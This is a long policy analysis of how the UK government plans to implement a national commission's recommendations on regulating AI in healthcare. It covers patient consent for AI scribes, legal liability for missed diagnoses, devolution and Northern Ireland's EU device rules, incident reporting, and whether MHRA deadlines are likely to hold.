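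Easier reporting would not catch every fault. A doctor who sees that an AI tool has missed one tumour will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, because doctors miss tumours too. A pattern of missed tumours may appear only when someone compares hundreds of results. Staff reports work better for faults that a person can see at once, such as a note that records the wrong drug. Staff are more likely to keep reporting if they hear what happened to their last report.

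ai@cam (2026) makes a wider point about the limits of regulation, which is that the practices that develop on wards and in clinics will influence how AI is used, whatever the formal requirements are. A hospital might have an excellent policy on checking AI results and a rota that leaves no time for it. A date for publishing guidance would therefore be less useful than a date by which hospitals must show that staff can follow it.

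### What patients would learn

The Commission wants a "proportionate" approach to telling patients that AI plays a part in their care. This may be less than many patients want. *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* reports on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in England for Healthwatch England, in which 81% wanted professionals to ask for explicit consent before using an AI scribe (a voice tool that writes up the consultation). Under current NHS guidance, services should make people aware of the tools, but patients do not have to opt in.

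People's comfort with a scribe depends on the subject of the conversation. Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent* reports that 48% of people were comfortable with one during routine checks such as blood pressure readings, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. It also reports that 89% were not aware of a scribe being used in their NHS appointments in the past year. This doesn't show that doctors failed to tell them, because many may not have had an appointment with a scribe.

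Smaller exercises had similar results. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes a study of 41 people. Participants were frustrated to learn that some NHS services were already using AI scribes, and they wanted patients to be told and to be able to opt out. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports a survey by the Patients Association, a charity, in which 71% of 243 respondents said it was very important to be told when AI is used in their care.

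According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026), patients who answered the Commission's call for evidence wanted consent and clarity, while professionals wanted explanations in proportion to the use. Both positions are reasonable, for different products. A patient who refuses an AI scribe loses little, because the doctor can type the note. But refusing software that sorts urgent scans may mean a longer wait for a result, and a hospital might struggle to run two queues. A rule could require doctors to offer an opt-out wherever they can easily work without the tool, and clear information everywhere else.

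Healthwatch England, which had asked for strong safeguards on AI scribes, published its findings in July, before the Commission reported. It does not appear to have assessed the final recommendations by 6 December 2026. Accepting a "proportionate" approach does not settle whether patients will be asked for explicit consent, as most of them wanted, so the plan should give a date for that decision.

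### Public information, influence and fair access

The Patients Association also asked for a public list of approved AI tools that explains what each one does, what its makers have tested it for, and what its limitations are. The Commission's proposal for public information on devices would meet part of this request. But an MHRA list of devices would leave out most simple scribes, which are perhaps the AI tools patients are most likely to encounter. The health departments would need to publish separate information about them.

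Safety figures can mislead without information on how much each product is used. Suppose one product has 40 reported incidents in a million scans and another has five in 10,000. The first has eight times as many reports, but the second has a reporting rate more than 12 times as high. Even the rates would be an unfair comparison if the second product's users were better at reporting incidents. The MHRA should therefore publish how widely hospitals use each device, which it can do only if manufacturers or hospitals supply the numbers.

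The Commission also wants patients and the public to have more influence, and Benneyworth agreed that they should be able to influence how AI is governed as well as receive information about it. The plan could make this measurable by requiring patient members on the groups that approve AI products in hospitals. A loose promise of "engagement" would let hospitals consult patients only after signing the contract, when it would be too late to change much.

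Fair access is hard to schedule because it depends on many of the other recommendations. In the foreword to the Commission's report, the chairs asked readers to judge every recommendation by its effect on everyone, not only the majority. However, the hospitals best prepared for AI will probably get new tools first, and many of them already have more specialists and better equipment. If a tool works, early access could widen the gap between their patients and others. Progress updates could show which areas have access to each major tool and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

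### When an AI tool misses a diagnosis

In an invented case, a hospital in England uses software to flag possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. In March it replaces its X-ray machine. In June the software marks a 61-year-old woman's image as normal, and a radiologist agrees. The following March, doctors find that she has lung cancer, and a second radiologist can see the tumour on the June image.

The hospital has to tell her about a serious safety incident and apologise, under a legal duty of candour. If she wants compensation, she cannot sue the software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's briefing. She would have to bring her claim against a person or an organisation:

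| Possible defendant | What she would have to show | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, as the radiologist's employer | No responsible body of radiologists would have approved of how he read the image | How far a careful radiologist may rely on the software |
| The hospital, for its own conduct | It was careless in how it introduced or monitored the software | Whether a reasonable hospital would have retested it on the new machine |
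| The manufacturer, for negligence | It was careless in design, testing or warnings | Whether it should have foreseen the problem with the new machine |
| The manufacturer, under product liability law | The software was a defective product | Whether software supplied online counts as a "product", and whether one miss makes it defective |

A missed cancer does not prove that the software is defective. If it finds 88% of cancers, as its manufacturer advertised, it will miss 12 in every 100 even when it works normally. To show a defect, the patient would need evidence that it did worse on images from the new machine, and the hospital might never have collected that evidence.

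She must also show that the delay harmed her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer patient's treatment by about nine months and cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected his claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived long-term even with prompt treatment. So even if the woman proved that everyone was careless, she might receive little or nothing for her reduced chance of survival.

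In practice, her simplest route is usually to claim against the hospital. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, would deal with the claim and could try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. NHS Resolution welcomed the recommendations on the day they came out (Edmunds, 2026, *NHS Resolution supports publication of national AI Commission report*).

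Several of the recommendations could help with a case like hers. A readiness check might have led the hospital to test the software on the new machine, and pooled monitoring might have found the problem before June. A better contract would have settled who had to arrange the test. If the hospital had told her that software read her X-ray, her lawyer would have known to ask for its records.

Such guidance may also affect court cases, even though it isn't law. Once most hospitals use the readiness toolbox, a judge could treat a hospital's failure to use it as evidence of negligence. This would make hospitals' duties clearer, but it could also expose small hospitals to legal claims if they lack the staff to use the toolbox.

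The Commission largely left product liability law alone. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, welcomed its recognition that clinicians should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she called it "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendation to update the law. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in moving blame away from doctors, but her criticism is fair because patients would still not know whether software is legally a product, even if a hospital and a manufacturer agreed by contract how to divide the cost.

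Before the Commission reported, Browne Jacobson wrote that the Taskforce would shortly publish a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Such a statement can explain how existing law probably applies, but it does not bind the courts or create new rights. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that clear accountability when things go wrong was "exactly what our recommendations deliver". That claim seems too strong while it is still uncertain how product liability law applies to software.

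Another gap is that the Commission's wording on redress covers only patients whose care "falls below what is reasonably expected". If the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer all acted reasonably, this wording might exclude the woman even though the error harmed her. Some countries compensate certain injured patients without requiring proof of fault. Such a scheme would cost money and need rules on which injuries count, since missed diagnoses that have nothing to do with AI also harm patients.

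The DHSC could call the first meeting early in 2027. It should include patients' representatives, NHS Resolution and manufacturers. The plan should also set a deadline for ministers to decide whether redress will cover patients harmed when nobody was at fault.

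## How can one plan cover four health services?

UK ministers can set deadlines for most changes to device law, but they run the health service only in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have their own health service, health minister and budget. If a task falls to hospitals in Glasgow, Cardiff or Belfast, the implementation plan needs a date that the devolved government has agreed to. EU device law also applies in Northern Ireland, so a reform passed in London may not apply there.

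### What London can decide alone

Device regulation and data protection are "reserved" matters, which means the UK Parliament decides them, according to a Scottish Parliament briefing of June 2024. This gives London power over most of the products. In *Health Services*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Smyth (2025) stated that most AI products used in UK health and social care are regulated as medical devices. However, this power covers what companies may sell, and doesn't extend to what hospitals do with the products after buying them.

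| Type of recommendation | Who has to act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for manufacturers | UK ministers, Parliament and the MHRA, for Great Britain | Classification, fines, change control plans |
| Use of products in the health services | Each nation's health department and its hospitals | Readiness toolbox, contracts, telling patients about AI |
| Work that needs both | The MHRA and the four health departments | Staged authorisation, incident reporting |

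Staged authorisation shows why the last row matters. UK ministers could create the legal route for Great Britain without Scotland's consent, but they could not make a Scottish health board supervise a new product. If only English hospitals took part, all the evidence would come from English patients and IT systems.

Redress is even harder to cover in one plan. The talks that the DHSC has to convene should include organisations "from England and the devolved authorities", HTN reported, but the department can only invite the devolved bodies, not instruct them. Their systems also differ. In Wales, health boards can already offer redress for smaller claims without a court case, under a statutory scheme, while England has no such scheme in force. Scotland has its own law of negligence. When the Commission reported, NHS Resolution published guidance on how its schemes apply to AI, according to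 Edmunds, but those schemes cover the NHS in England.

Some work can be done once for all four services. The General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council regulate doctors and nurses throughout the UK, so each could set a single standard for what its profession should know about AI. The health services would still have to find the time and money for training.

UK government funding would not guarantee that all four health services follow one plan. When the UK government spends more on health in England, the devolved governments normally receive a share based on population, but they can choose how to spend it. Even if the Treasury fully funded AI training in England, the Scottish government could spend its whole share on other things.

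### What the devolved governments have said

The MHRA announced on 6 October that ministers had set out how the recommendations would be "delivered across the UK". On the page that introduces its explainers, the MHRA promised a "coordinated, UK-wide approach to implementation", and the Health Research Authority used almost the same words. This could mean one deadline for all four nations or four sets of deadlines that officials try to align, and a hospital manager in Swansea would need to know which.

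The press release came from the MHRA and three figures in UK-level government: James Frith, Kanishka Narayan and Lord Willetts. As of 6 December 2026, none of the Scottish Government, the Welsh Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Health appears to have published its own statement, which would be the best evidence that it endorses the response. They may have agreed in private or be waiting for the draft plan, so the lack of statements does not mean they object. But nobody can yet hold them publicly to a date. It is also unclear whether they will have seats on the planned oversight structure.

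The devolved governments did have a channel to the Commission through its working group on the devolved authorities, chaired by Catherine Sudlow, director of the Usher Institute at the University of Edinburgh. The British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE* says the group's task is to engage with governments and health authorities in the four nations, so that the work reflects regional perspectives and stays consistent with national frameworks. A government can take part in the group without accepting any deadline that follows from its work.

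The geographical scope of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was never entirely clear. The minutes of its first meeting describe the ambition as making "Great Britain" the fastest and safest place to regulate medical AI, which leaves out Northern Ireland. The MHRA also said the Commission would help deliver the 10-Year Health Plan, which covers only England. Recommendations written partly to serve an English plan may not match what the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland want to do first.

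Scotland already has its own plans. Its five-year AI strategy runs to 2031 and lists regulation among the areas for action, according to HTN's *Scottish Government five-year AI strategy and AI Stack* (2026). The Scottish Parliament briefing says the Scottish Government was also writing guidance in 2024 for health and social care organisations on adopting AI. If the DHSC now produces a readiness toolbox, Scottish ministers will have to decide whether to adopt it, adapt it or keep to their own guidance.

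Wales offers an encouraging precedent in its use of the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which summarises the rules for people who develop or buy AI. NICE, the Care Quality Commission, the Health Research Authority and the MHRA jointly built the service. Health Business' *Support for AI technologies in Welsh healthcare* reports that Wales's own AI Commission for Health and Social Care, which is separate from the UK body, endorsed it for use there. The readiness toolbox could spread in the same way, with one team writing it and each government choosing whether to use it. This is much easier for an advice website than for a duty that costs hospitals money.

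Elections affect who can make these choices. Scotland and Wales voted in May 2026, between the Commission's call for evidence and its final report. Northern Ireland's next Assembly election is due in May 2027, so its ministers may be unable to make new commitments in the weeks when the UK government wants to finish the full plan.

### Northern Ireland and EU law

After Brexit, the UK and the EU wanted to avoid checks on goods at the Irish land border. Their solution, now called the Windsor Framework, keeps Northern Ireland under some EU laws on goods, including the regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests. The MHRA enforces these regulations in Northern Ireland, so it works with two sets of rules, one for Northern Ireland and one for Great Britain.

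When the EU amends a law on the list, the new version normally applies in Northern Ireland automatically. The European Commission proposed changes to both device regulations in December 2025, and any the EU adopts would usually apply there without a vote in the UK Parliament. However, under a procedure called the Stormont brake, 30 of the Assembly's 90 members, from at least two parties, can ask the UK government to block an amendment that would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life.

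The EU AI Act does not apply in Northern Ireland automatically. The EU passed it in 2024, after the UK and the EU had drawn up the list, and it is a new law rather than an amended version of a device regulation. They would have to agree to add it, and UK ministers would normally need cross-community support in the Assembly before agreeing. A Belfast company that also sells in Dublin must still comply with the Act for its EU sales.

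For a company with software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, the two markets would compare like this:

| | Great Britain | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | EU Medical Devices Regulation |
| Who can change it | UK ministers, with Parliament's approval | The EU |
| Accepted mark | UKCA (the British mark) or CE | CE |
| Likely class | I or IIa, depending on the stated purpose | IIa or above |
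| Predetermined change control plans | Expected in law from June 2027 | No formal equivalent in the present regulation |
| Staged authorisation | Under exploration | No general route |

If the company retrains its model in autumn 2027, it could release the new version in Great Britain under an approved change control plan. In Northern Ireland, the body that certified the product under EU law might need to examine the update first. A hospital in Liverpool could then have the new version months before one in Belfast, and the company would have to support and monitor both versions. It could avoid this by holding the update back everywhere, but it would then gain nothing from the British reform.

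Staged authorisation would divide the markets more sharply. A product with only a British early-use permission could not go on sale in Northern Ireland. A Belfast hospital might be able to use it in a clinical study, but the study would need its own approvals. A start-up might delay launching in Northern Ireland because its 1.9 million people are less than 3% of the UK population. The Commission hoped for "world-first access", but patients in Northern Ireland would get such products after the rest of the UK, if at all.

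The simplest way to sell throughout the UK is to meet the EU's rules, because Great Britain also accepts the CE mark. A company that does this can follow one set of rules but gets little from the British reforms. Some of those reforms could widen the gap between the rules in Great Britain and Northern Ireland, but the gap will narrow if the 2027 consultation leads to more software being moved out of Class I. The plan should therefore state whether each change to device law will apply in Northern Ireland and, if it won't, what companies and hospitals there should do.

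### Who has to act in England

England has only one government to satisfy, but several bodies share the work:

- **The DHSC** makes health policy and would probably lead on the readiness toolbox.
- **NHS England** runs the health service day to day. It looks after national IT standards, incident reporting and much of the training of staff.
- **NICE** can oblige the NHS in England to fund a treatment by recommending it in a technology appraisal, but most of its other guidance is advisory.
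- **The Care Quality Commission** registers and inspects hospitals and GP practices. If its inspectors asked for a completed readiness check, hospitals would have a strong reason to do one.

In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the DHSC. It originally aimed to finish within two years, around when the full implementation plan is due. NHS England exists by law, so the merger needs an Act of Parliament, and NHS England keeps its legal duties until that Act takes effect.

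The merger makes it risky to assign deadlines to NHS England. Suppose the plan gives NHS England until December 2027 to connect two reporting systems. If NHS England closes before then, the DHSC will inherit the task, but the people who understood it may have left. Ministers said they expected to cut the combined workforce by about half. The plan could reduce the risk by naming the post responsible for each deadline and the post that takes over after the merger.

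The merger should make responsibility clearer. At present, the department can blame NHS England for failing to deliver its policy, and NHS England can reply that the policy came without money. Once they merge, the health secretary will answer for both. However, outsiders may find out about delays later. NHS England holds board meetings in public and publishes the papers, while a government department usually publishes much less about its own projects. The promised progress updates would have to provide the missing information.

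The government also said in its 10-Year Health Plan that it would transfer the work of HSSIB, the safety investigator, to the Care Quality Commission. Any task given to either body needs the same care in deciding who will be responsible for it in 2028.

### One faulty product, four reporting systems

Incident reporting depends on more than the MHRA. The agency runs the Yellow Card scheme and can redesign the form when it likes, but many reports start in systems it does not control.

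In a hypothetical case, a company updates software that looks for broken bones on X-rays, and the new version starts to miss wrist fractures. Hospitals in Leeds, Glasgow, Cardiff and Belfast each notice one missed fracture in the same week. The MHRA could spot the pattern only if it receives all four reports and each gives the product's name and version number.

| Nation | Where staff report a faulty device | Who would have to change the system |
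|---|---|---|
| England | The NHS's national incident service, and separately a Yellow Card to the MHRA | NHS England, and the DHSC after the merger |
| Scotland | The Incident Reporting and Investigation Centre, which shares reports with the MHRA | NHS National Services Scotland |
| Wales | A shared NHS Wales incident system, and a Yellow Card to the MHRA | The NHS Wales bodies that run the shared system |
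| Northern Ireland | The Northern Ireland Adverse Incident Centre | The Department of Health |

The MHRA would first have to decide what every report about an AI product must contain. In each nation, the organisation that runs the reporting system would then have to agree to collect those details, pay for the work and send the reports on. The health department or employers there would also have to tell staff to fill in the new fields. That makes at least nine decisions, one by the MHRA and two in each nation, not counting changes to individual hospitals' software.

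The four nations would probably not finish at the same time. Wales could be quick because its health boards share a system. Scotland has one centre for device incidents, but 14 territorial health boards would need to change local practice. England has by far the most hospitals and GP practices to reach, and would have to reach them during the merger.

If the plan sets a single deadline for this recommendation, the MHRA could mark it complete on the day it launches a better web form, even if reports from Glasgow still lacked version numbers. Five dates would show progress more accurately, with one for the MHRA's list of required details and one for each nation's first complete reports.

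The four governments have worked this way before, publishing a joint UK Rare Diseases Framework with shared priorities in January 2021 and then each writing its own action plan. England's came out 13 months later, in February 2022, and Scotland's came last, in December 2022. On the same timetable, a UK plan for the AI recommendations in spring 2027 would be followed by the first national plan in 2028 and the last in 2029. The governments could shorten that by writing their parts while the UK plan is still a draft, but they would need to receive the draft early enough for their ministers to change it.

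## Are the dates likely to hold?

The full implementation plan will probably come out by the end of June 2027, or a few months later at worst. The dates in it that depend on new law are much less likely to hold. The MHRA met none of its ten main deadlines across three earlier timetables for regulating medical devices.

### Three earlier timetables

In October 2022 the MHRA published a roadmap for its Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme, which it had announced the year before. The roadmap listed more than 30 pieces of work, including guidance, new law and experiments, but set a deadline for only five. The MHRA intended to publish first drafts of those five before the end of 2022 and to announce later batches "in due course".

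New medical device regulations for Great Britain were due to take effect in July 2023. In autumn 2022 the government delayed them by a year, and the MHRA extended its acceptance of EU-approved devices to July 2024, according to Mondaq's *Latest on software and AI devices from the MHRA*. The government later moved the main changes to July 2025.

The MHRA released another roadmap on 9 January 2024. By then the 2021 consultation had led to a detailed government response but "no concrete changes", as Freshfields' *UK MHRA issues Roadmap towards new medical devices rules* put it. The new timetable was more specific:

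- **Surveillance.** Stronger post-market surveillance rules would take effect towards the end of 2024, MedTech Intelligence reported.
- **Core regulations.** These would follow in 2025 through four statutory instruments, according to Baker McKenzie's *MHRA roadmap for future UK medical device legislation* (2024). UKAuthority's *MHRA sets roadmap for new medtech regulations* adds that a draft was due towards the end of 2024. Burges Salmon expected the regulations to reach Parliament in early 2025 and to be in place by July.

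| Timetable | What was due | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 roadmap | Draft guidance on stating a product's intended purpose | End of 2022 | Came out in March 2023 |
| 2022 roadmap | Draft review of how the MHRA detects incidents involving software | End of 2022 | Still on the list of future work in June 2023 |
| 2022 roadmap | Draft document linking good machine-learning practice to the law | End of 2022 | Still on the list of future work in June 2023 |
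| 2022 roadmap | Draft guidance on bias | End of 2022 | Government was still promising guidance in March 2025 |
| 2022 roadmap | Draft principles on AI that changes after sale | End of 2022 | Related joint principles came out in October 2023 |
| Original date for the new regime | New device regulations in force | July 2023 | Expected in June 2027 |
| January 2024 roadmap | Surveillance rules in force | End of 2024 | Took effect in June 2025 |
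| January 2024 roadmap | Draft core regulations | End of 2024 | Came out in May 2026 |
| January 2024 roadmap | Core regulations before Parliament | Early 2025 | Adoption expected in December 2026 |
| January 2024 roadmap | Core regulations in force | July 2025 | Expected in June 2027 |

The MHRA delivered three of the ten late, and a fourth late and in a different form. Three more depend on regulations that are not yet in force. The public record does not clearly show that the other three were finished.

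The count is a little unfair to the MHRA. Four of the rows concern the same core regulations, so one long delay counts four times. The table also leaves out smaller steps, such as the talks with industry planned for early 2024, some of which may have happened on time. The MHRA may also have finished some of the 2022 drafts without updating its list, because in June 2023 it still described the guidance on intended purpose as future work, three months after publishing it. But in July 2023 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the agency was still preparing its detailed guidance on AI devices.

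The guidance on intended purpose was about three months late, the surveillance rules about six, and the draft core regulations about 16. The whole regime will be almost four years late if it takes effect in June 2027. The MHRA could issue the guidance on its own, while the regulations needed ministers, government lawyers and Parliament. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that guidance is normally months late and that legislation could quite possibly be years late.

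The 2024 roadmap is also a reason for caution, because its regulations were late even though it was well designed. It had dates, and *MHRA details plans for future medical device, IVD regulations* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the MHRA had named 11 future core regulations to discuss. The work also had a named lead at the MHRA, Squire, who gave a public update on progress in *Med Tech Regulatory Reform* (2024). Dates and a named lead make a delay easier to see, but the lead also needs enough staff and timely access to government lawyers.

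### Old promises with new dates

Several of the Commission's recommendations repeat work that the MHRA had already promised in 2022:

| Promised in the 2022 roadmap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on managing changes to software | Draft due this month |
| Change control plans in law | In the draft regulations of May 2026 |
| New classification rules for software | Consultation due in 2027 |
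| An "airlock process" giving early access under close monitoring | Government will explore staged authorisation |
| Guidance on human factors | Recommended again by the Commission |
| Better detection and reporting of incidents | Recommended again by the Commission |

Some of the work the government has accepted was already overdue. Officials have had four years to think about these problems, which should help them write the guidance quickly. That groundwork should help much less with the legislation, where drafting and competition for ministers' time caused much of the delay.

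The table also shows how a timetable can fail without anyone announcing a missed deadline. The web page for the MHRA's *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme* (2021) last changed on 14 June 2023. The programme's later batches had no deadlines to miss. A new roadmap followed in 2024, then a new Commission in 2025, and each time attention moved to the new promises. If the progress updates promised for 2027 stop after a year or two, the same could happen to the 44 recommendations.

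### Reasons to expect better

The government answered the Commission in 26 days, much faster than before. It took seven months to respond to the 2021 consultation, and it didn't reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council's November 2022 report on AI devices until March 2025. The speed is better evidence that ministers agree with the recommendations than that the government can deliver them. Agreement still saves time, because ministers don't have to spend the winter arguing about which recommendations to accept, but it also means they haven't dropped any of the hard ones.

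A general election is also less likely to delay the work this time. When the MHRA published its January 2024 roadmap, Burges Salmon warned that the dates did not allow for the coming general election. The election took place that July, and the core regulations missed their 2025 dates. The next general election need not happen until August 2029, more than two years after the work is due to finish in spring 2027.

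The first steps also build on existing work. The guidance on changes can draw on the February 2026 workshop and the May draft regulations, and the AI Airlock is funded until 2029. The MHRA has done reasonably well at meeting recent deadlines for work it controls. It published its strategy two weeks late and opened Airlock Phase 3 in the promised year. This record is more relevant to the draft guidance than the history of the core regulations is.

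### Money and staff

When it announced the response, the MHRA mentioned new money only for the Airlock, which will get £1.2 million a year. If a specialist costs £80,000 a year in salary and overheads, the Airlock's money would pay for 15 specialists and leave nothing for testing. Earlier sums were also modest. The government mentioned £1 million in March 2025. It also gave the agency £10 million over two years in the 2023 Budget, but that £10 million was for faster access to new medicines and technologies in general.

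The NHS has far more to spend on technology. In June 2025 the government announced an extra £29 billion for the health service, about £10 billion of it for technology, according to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*. This would raise the NHS technology budget by almost half. For every pound the Airlock receives over three years, the NHS would have about £2,800 for technology. The comparison is rough, because the £10 billion also pays for things like electronic records, and the Airlock is only part of what the MHRA spends on AI. But it suggests that the government is spending much more on adoption than on the extra regulation that adoption needs.

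The MHRA's specialists also have a busy few months. By summer 2027 the agency has to consult on its draft guidance, prepare for the new device regulations, finish the technology reforms due in April and run two sandboxes. It also has to write the implementation plan and start work on classification. Much of this work needs people who understand both software and device law, and companies can usually pay them more than the agency can. If the MHRA moves staff to meet one deadline, it may miss another.

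Hospitals have their own shortages. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest scans to 66 hospital trusts. Researchers led by University College London found that contracting took between four and ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools. Busy staff and old IT systems were among the causes. The programme had money, willing hospitals and a single purpose, while the recommendations on readiness, monitoring and training require more work from hospitals, including many that have not volunteered.

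### Forty-four entries and one deadline

The number of recommendations alone makes it hard to have them all ready by the deadline. If each of the 44 independently had a 95% chance of having an agreed owner and date by then, the chance that all of them would be ready would be only about 10%. On average, about two would not be ready.

Because the entries are linked, a funding dispute between the DHSC and the Treasury could delay ten at once, and a quick settlement could release all ten. But the MHRA will probably still have to choose between delaying the plan and publishing it with gaps. Publishing would be better, as long as the plan gives a date for each missing decision. Delaying it could keep hospitals and companies waiting for 42 recommendations because two others are difficult.

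### What people outside government say

Most published reactions address the recommendations' content, and many came out before the government had set any dates. The University of Cambridge's ai@cam came closest to judging delivery. It wrote on the day of the Commission's report that the next task was to build institutions that can "adopt, adapt, monitor, and learn from" AI in healthcare. It argued that hospitals must ask whether the model is safe and whether particular staff are using the system safely for a particular purpose.

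ai@cam also warned that keeping a human "in the loop" can become superficial when the system has in practice already settled the decision. A hospital could meet a deadline for human oversight by adding a sign-off button that doctors press without reading. If the plan measures only whether the button exists, the MHRA could report success on time and patients would be no safer.

Jennifer Dixon, who sat on the Commission and supports its recommendations, told Healthcare Management that policymakers now needed to "strengthen the infrastructure" for AI, which suggests she does not think the recommendations are enough.

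The industry body techUK (2026) praised the Commission's evidence as more thorough than that of any earlier review of the subject. techUK has worked closely with both Alastair Denniston and Lawrence Tallon. Its support makes industry resistance less likely to delay the guidance, but it wrote in June, when there was no timetable to assess.

Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS to adopt new technology, found little about cost-effectiveness in the Commission's summary of evidence. Its paper *Aligning vision and reality* warns that the NHS could approve products that work technically but deliver little value at scale. Adding an economic assessment would take more time and involve NICE more heavily, making the timetable harder to meet. The delay might still be worthwhile for expensive products.

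Patient safety groups have said less about the dates, and no independent group appears to have endorsed them. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) repeats the official announcement without assessing whether the timetable is realistic. HSSIB welcomed the recommendations in September, before the timetable existed. Denniston told Healthcare Today that he was "delighted" with the response, but he chaired the Commission whose advice ministers had just accepted.

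### Speed or careful consultation

The case for speed is that the NHS is adopting AI tools before the new rules arrive. In July 2026 it announced "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence tools" to speed up care and cut waiting times (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). Suppose 50 hospitals install a tool for sorting urgent scans in 2027, while it is still a self-declared Class I product. If the law moves it to a higher class in 2030, ministers will have to either give the manufacturer time to comply or make the hospitals switch the tool off. They will nearly always give the manufacturer time. Each year of delay therefore adds products that may stay under the old rules for several more years.

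The case for patience is that bad rules are hard to undo. The EU repeatedly had to extend the deadlines for its device regulations, and Burges Salmon reported in 2024 that the MHRA hoped a phased approach would help it avoid similar problems and keep existing devices available. Delay also had the accidental benefit that Great Britain did not adopt the international classification scheme in July 2023, just as companies began to build medical products on large language models. If it had, ministers might already be rewriting the rules.

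Consultation takes up little of the time needed to make regulations. For the surveillance rules, it took two months out of 45. The government could give patients, small companies and GP practices a full three months to reply in 2027 and still finish years sooner than last time, if it had lawyers ready to draft the regulations afterwards. Cutting the consultation to six weeks would save little time and would mostly exclude people without a policy team.

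In the meantime, the MHRA could also reduce the risk by publishing a list of the Class I products it considers most likely to move to a higher class, so that hospitals know which ones to check more carefully before signing a long contract. Manufacturers would object, with some justification, to having their products listed before any consultation. Describing types of product without naming companies would be fairer and nearly as useful.

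### Signs to watch before spring 2027

| When | On course | Off course |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | The MHRA publishes draft guidance on changes, with a closing date for comments | It publishes only general principles, or nothing by the end of January |
| By 31 December 2026 | The government publishes a draft plan that lists all 44 recommendations | Only selected organisations see a draft |
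| By the end of January | Both Houses approve the new device regulations | Ministers have not yet laid them before Parliament |
| By the end of January | The MHRA names the first companies in Airlock Phase 3 | It is still inviting applications |
| By the end of March | The MHRA gives the month in which the classification consultation will open | It still says only "2027" |
| By the end of April | The MHRA has a budget for the work in 2027–28 and has finished its April reforms | It is recruiting for a plan it has already published |
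| Before the full plan | The devolved governments say which dates they accept | They learn their dates from the published plan |

The device regulations may be the best indication of whether the dates will hold. If they don't take effect in June 2027 as expected, the government will again be late with a law it has been working on since 2021, and a plan that promised new classification rules by 2029 would be hard to believe.

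A late draft plan would matter less by itself. The four governments would still have time to comment if it came out in mid-January, but if it came out in March, they would have to settle their objections within weeks or the UK government would have to publish dates that not everyone had agreed to.

Elections also make publication unlikely in some weeks of spring. Much of Great Britain holds local elections on 6 May 2027, and Northern Ireland votes in the same month. Officials usually avoid major announcements in the weeks before an election, so if the full plan is not out by mid-April, it will probably have to wait until after the votes. That would leave about six weeks before the end of spring, even by the latest definition.

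Even if the plan arrives on time, vague entries could be a bad sign. Readers can check this quickly by looking up classification, the readiness toolbox and redress, which depend on Parliament, hospitals and the DHSC respectively. If all three have a named lead and a month for the next decision, the plan is probably sound. Comparing the full plan with the draft would also show whether the timetable has slipped before work has begun, for example if a firm date in the draft has become "from 2028" in the final version.
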